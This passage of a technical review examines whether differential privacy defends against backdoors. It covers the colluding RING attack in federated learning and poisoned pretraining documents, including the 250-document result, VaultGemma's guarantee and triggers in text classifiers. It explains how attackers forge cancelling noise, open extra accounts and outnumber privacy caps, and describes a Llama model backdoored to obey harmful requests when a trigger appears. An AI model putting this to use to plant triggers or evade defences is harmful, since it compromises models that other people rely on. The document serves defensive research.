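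A tighter clipping bound has a similar effect because the clients scale their noise to it. With C = 1 instead of 10 on MNIST, the same three defences limited RING to 17–19%, but accuracy was only 59–67%.

The ε = 10 result conflicts with the usual argument for privacy as a defence. Group privacy gives a better bound at ε = 5 than at ε = 10, but a server using Krum, Flame or FreqFed was much safer at ε = 10. The result also qualifies Li and colleagues' statement that RING works regardless of ε. At ε = 0.5, RING usually kept a high ASR, but accuracy on MNIST was between 11% and 22%, so the backdoored model was useless.

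The main experiments also put six attackers in every attack round. In a further test, the server picked clients at random. When 5% of all clients were malicious, only about half the rounds included two or more of them, and the ASR on MNIST ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the defence. With 10% malicious clients, the ASR ranged from 81% to 98%, and with 20% it was above 97% in every case tested.

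Whether a defence detects RING also depends on how the data are divided among clients. On Sentiment-140, Flame favoured RING's updates under one division of the tweets but detected them effectively under another. A developer cannot rely on having a favourable division, because a server in federated learning usually does not know how its clients' data differ.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The server could look for the reduced variance of RING's perturbations. Li and colleagues call the difference subtle and note that it becomes easier to detect as ε rises and privacy weakens. But in a large model it might be measurable even at a small ε. With six colluders, the perturbations are about 9% shorter than real noise, while the length of real noise with a known standard deviation varies by less than 0.1% in a model with a million parameters.

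None of the six defences makes this comparison. It would be harder in practice, because the length of an update also depends on the client's data and local training, and attackers who expected the test might find a way to evade it.

If the server instead discards some updates at random, the perturbations no longer cancel completely, but Li and colleagues show why this defense works poorly. With four colluders and a server that keeps half of all updates, the noise left in the malicious part has a squared length only 3/8 as large as if the attackers had added independent noise. In their MNIST test at ε = 1, discarding more updates reduced RING's ASR only slightly and accuracy by more.

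Weighting clients differently also disturbs the cancellation. The main experiments already weighted clients by the size of their datasets, and a further test used more uneven weights. The ASR stayed at 100% on MNIST and about 94% on CIFAR-10.

A deadline might exclude colluders because they need time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that an honest client on a fast connection needs 5.2 seconds to train ResNet18 and 0.7 seconds to exchange data with the server. Colluders would need roughly 0.7 seconds more, so a deadline of about six seconds could separate the two groups. This works only if all clients have similar computers and connections. With phones, a deadline would mostly exclude people with slow devices, and the model would learn less from their data.

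The server can also add its own noise after combining the updates, which the attackers cannot cancel. Flame already adds a little, and RING still worked against it. Li and colleagues also tested central DP on top of the local noise for MNIST. Raising central privacy from almost none to a level they call strong lowered the ASR from 99.91% to 42.45%, but it also lowered accuracy from 88.24% to 11.18%. That is about as accurate as random guessing on ten digits, so this is hardly a usable defence. Both the clients' noise and the server's degrade the honest updates, while only the server's degrades the malicious ones.

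If the clients trust the server, central DP alone would make more sense. The server could then inspect updates that carry no local noise, so attackers couldn't pass off malicious changes as privacy noise. The developer would still have to show that the inspection preserves privacy, since an honest client's update can affect which other updates the server discards. Li and colleagues rule out central DP for their setting because it doesn't protect clients from a server that spies on them.

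### When the server sees only the sum

Many developers who distrust the server want to use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing individual updates. This prevents the server from using any of the six defences, all of which need to inspect them.

Secure aggregation does not change the sum, so it does not remove a backdoor from it. RING's perturbations would still cancel, but attackers could skip them, since no one could see that their updates looked different. Li and colleagues expect attacks to do as well with secure aggregation as without it, but did not test this.

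A server can still retrain the combined model on clean data, as Fenaux and colleagues did, because retraining does not require access to individual updates. RING's perturbations have already cancelled by then, so they do not help the backdoor survive retraining. Against strong backdoors, though, Fenaux and colleagues also relied on another defence before retraining, and that defence may require access to individual updates.

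Li and colleagues cite one method that aims for both privacy and robustness, *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2025), but did not include it among the six defences they tested. Gu, Li and Xiong describe it as differentially private and "Byzantine-robust", meaning that it should tolerate participants who send arbitrary messages. RING's success against defences that look for suspicious updates does not show that it would also defeat *DP-BREM*. Testing RING against *DP-BREM* would be more informative than testing it against another defence that compares noisy updates, because the honest clients' noise already put the six defences at a disadvantage.

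### What happens to the honest clients' privacy

RING does not weaken the differential privacy of the honest clients in these experiments. Each honest client clips its records' gradients and adds its own noise before sending anything. The guarantee for those records depends on these two steps, and nothing the server or the attackers do afterwards can undo it.

Attackers can influence the shared model that honest clients use to compute their next gradients, and might tamper with it to increase the actual leakage, as Feng and Tramèr did with starting weights. But the proof for DP-SGD holds for any model parameters, so if an honest client trains with ε = 5, the leakage about any of its records stays within that limit.

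This would no longer hold if the clients shared the work of adding noise. With secure aggregation, 30 clients could each add a thirtieth of the variance that central DP requires, so that only the sum has enough noise. This loses less accuracy than having every client add enough noise to protect itself. But if six clients skip their share, or forge shares that add up to zero, the sum has only 80% of the intended variance, and the true ε is higher than the stated one. A developer who expects up to six dishonest clients can prevent this by having each client add a twenty-fourth of the required variance. If all 30 are honest, the standard deviation of the total noise is then about 12% higher than necessary.

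## Poisoned documents and privately trained language models

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that companies collect largely from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can poison a model by getting enough planted documents into its training data, without joining a federated system or submitting gradients.

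### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

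The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, including some on half or double the usual amount of text.

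The backdoor's effect was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means that the text has noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were never enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. None of the models were trained with differential privacy.

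Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the diluting effect of the extra clean text. The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned records, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate.

Models are easy to teach to produce gibberish, and Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning in the study's tests, although Souly and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors in larger models survived.

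A constant number of poisoned documents makes this attack easier to compare with DP, because group privacy also depends on the number of units the attacker plants, not their share of the data.

### A language model pretrained with DP

Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that it was then the largest language model with public weights trained with DP from the start. They trained it using DP-SGD with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

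The next table gives some of the model's scores in percent. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, ARC-E has easy science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it was less factually accurate than Gemma 3. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training data.

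### What protection per sequence covers

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain the guarantee informally. The model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. The same applies to a planted association between a trigger and gibberish.

The guarantee protects individual sequences, regardless of who wrote the text in them. Preprocessing splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so an attacker who writes one very long page has planted many units. Anthropic similarly points out that, in general, an attacker who can get one poisoned page into the training data could make that page longer. The training mixture can also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

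Memorisation tests show how much repetition matters. Google prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples and detected no case in which it reproduced the rest. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size trained without DP. The researchers could not check how often the passages occurred in VaultGemma's own training data. Still, DP seems to have almost eliminated the reproduction of ordinary samples but reduced that of frequently repeated passages by only about 30%. A backdoor depends on the same kind of repetition, although these passages were not backdoors.

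### How 250 documents compare with ε = 2

The following figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment. Suppose a model with VaultGemma's guarantee, trained on clean text, produces gibberish after a trigger 1% of the time. Under the pure-DP cap from group privacy, one planted sequence can raise this rate to at most 7.4%, and two can raise it to at most 55%. With three, the cap exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the rate. Keeping the cap below 100% for 250 planted sequences requires an ε below about 0.018.

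The 250 documents would also fill about 410 full sequences rather than 250, because they averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. For 410 sequences, ε would have to be below about 0.011.

The pure-DP cap is too pessimistic when only a few sequences are planted, because ε = 2 at such a tiny δ mostly reflects extremely rare outcomes of the noise. VaultGemma's training settings allow a closer estimate. Its 13 trillion training tokens form about 12.7 billion sequences, and it was trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch. With the reported noise multiplier of 0.614, the approximate formula for Gaussian DP gives μ ≈ 0.047. The cap is then 1.4% for three planted sequences and reaches 50% at about 50. At 250 it is practically 100%, so the closer estimate provides no useful guarantee against this attack.

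Each sequence enters about four batches during the run. If the gradients of 410 planted sequences always had the maximum length C and pointed the same way, they would add up to about 1,670C. That is 8.6 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, which is about 194C. The noise in other directions might still spoil the backdoor, so this does not show that the attack would work.

### Why more text helps the defender

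If attackers need the same 250 poisoned documents however large the dataset is, ordinary training is harder to protect, but private training gains an advantage. The developer can use more text to lower ε, while the guarantee still has to cover only 250 documents. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data instead, the guarantee would have to cover a larger group as the dataset grew.

Sinha and McKenna found that how well a private model learns depends mainly on its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise divided by the batch size. A developer with ten times as much text could make both the batches and the noise multiplier ten times larger. The noise-batch ratio would stay the same, so the model should be about as good as before, but any one sequence would be much harder to detect.

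With VaultGemma's other settings unchanged, this would give μ ≈ 0.0021, or an ε of about 0.011. From the same 1% starting point, the Gaussian cap would be under 4% for 250 planted sequences and about 7% for 410. That would be a meaningful guarantee against an attack of the size that worked in ordinary pretraining.

The developer would also need about 130 trillion tokens and ten times the computing power to train a model no more capable than VaultGemma. The guarantee depends on how many documents an attacker plants, and an attacker may plant more than they need. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets give attackers more places to insert text. With 2,000 planted sequences, the cap in this example would return to 97%.

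### Tests on text classifiers

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried private training as a defence against poisoning in language processing, which they believed no one had done before. They added the trigger phrase "differential privacy" to a small number of training texts and gave these texts false labels. The models they attacked included BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, which they trained to classify film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and short questions (TREC).

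They tested clipping and noise separately and together, a comparison that Oprea and Jagielski did not make. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against BERT, minus the rate of the same error on texts without the trigger. The last column compares accuracy with no defence to accuracy with both clipping and noise.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts | No defence | Clipping only | Noise only | Both | Accuracy |
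|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 100 | 90.7% | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 88.2% → 86.8% |
| DBPedia | 500 | 75.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 95.6% → 99.2% |
| TREC | 25 | 100% | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 95.8% → 87.4% |

Clipping and noise together worked better than either alone at the same setting, but each could also work by itself. On DBPedia, a clipping bound 100 times tighter reduced the attack success rate to zero without any noise, and so did doubling the noise without clipping. Accuracy stayed at about 99% in both cases. Similar changes nearly eliminated the backdoor on IMDb, with accuracy of 85% to 86%. TREC was the only dataset where the combination had a clear advantage over everything else tested.

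The ASR depended heavily on the exact value of C, as it had for image triggers. For a smaller network on DBPedia, the ASR was 0.2% with C = 10⁻⁵ and 98.8% with C = 10⁻⁴, while accuracy was almost the same.

Xu and colleagues do not report ε, and their noise was too weak to give a useful privacy guarantee. On IMDb and DBPedia, the combined defence used a noise multiplier of 0.005, so one text's clipped gradient could be up to 200 times as large as the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. Across all of BERT's parameters, though, the noise has a total length of about 52C, where C is the clipping threshold, while the clipped gradients of a batch of 32 texts add up to at most 32C. Noise can therefore disrupt training substantially while giving almost no privacy.

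### Fine-tuning with a stated ε

Waheed and colleagues' private fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B is closer to current practice and has a stated privacy budget. Private training raised the number of poisoned texts needed for a reliable backdoor more than tenfold. If pretraining behaved the same way, an attacker might need a few thousand documents instead of 250, which is still a tiny part of a web-scale dataset. This is a guess, because teaching a classifier a false label differs from teaching a language model to produce gibberish.

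A simple filter called ONION did better against the larger attacks. It uses a language model to find words that are out of place, and deletes them from both the training texts and the finished model's inputs. The ASR stayed at about 8% whether the attacker had planted 6 texts or 3,367, and accuracy fell by about two points. The trigger in this test was a meaningless word, which is easy for such a filter to find. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably be harder to remove.

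*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tests DP against a different kind of backdoor, one that the publisher of a pretrained model plants to reveal the data customers later use for fine-tuning. DP is meant to prevent this kind of harm, since the attacker wants the customer's records. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD sharply reduced how much text the attacker could recover, even at ε = 16. But the model's accuracy in mathematics fell by 67–91%, so the paper does not treat DP as a practical defence.

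None of these experiments tested a backdoor against private pretraining. Souly and colleagues pretrained on poisoned text without DP, Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation, and the two classification studies used already pretrained models or small networks. The most useful next experiment would repeat the 250-document attack with DP-SGD and increase the number of documents until the backdoor worked.

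### Protection per user or per source

Sinha and McKenna say that user-level DP would be better when it is clear which user each piece of data came from. It would also be better against an attacker with one account, because all 250 documents would count as a single unit, and at ε = 2 the cap would be 7.4% however much the attacker wrote.

The attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. Three are enough to push the pure-DP cap past 100%. At the prices that Cao and colleagues cite for verified Google accounts, even 250 would cost at most $125. The guarantee would still hold for each honest user, but because the developer treats each account as a separate user, the cap on the attack would weaken as one person controls more accounts. To limit the attacker, the developer would have to verify that each account belongs to a different person, which DP cannot do.

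Much of the public web has no reliable record of who wrote what, so a developer might protect each website instead of each author. An attacker could then register many sites or post on other people's sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia counted as one unit, the guarantee would cover all of these edits together. But the trainer would have to clip Wikipedia's entire contribution to the length allowed for a single small site, so the model would learn much less from it.
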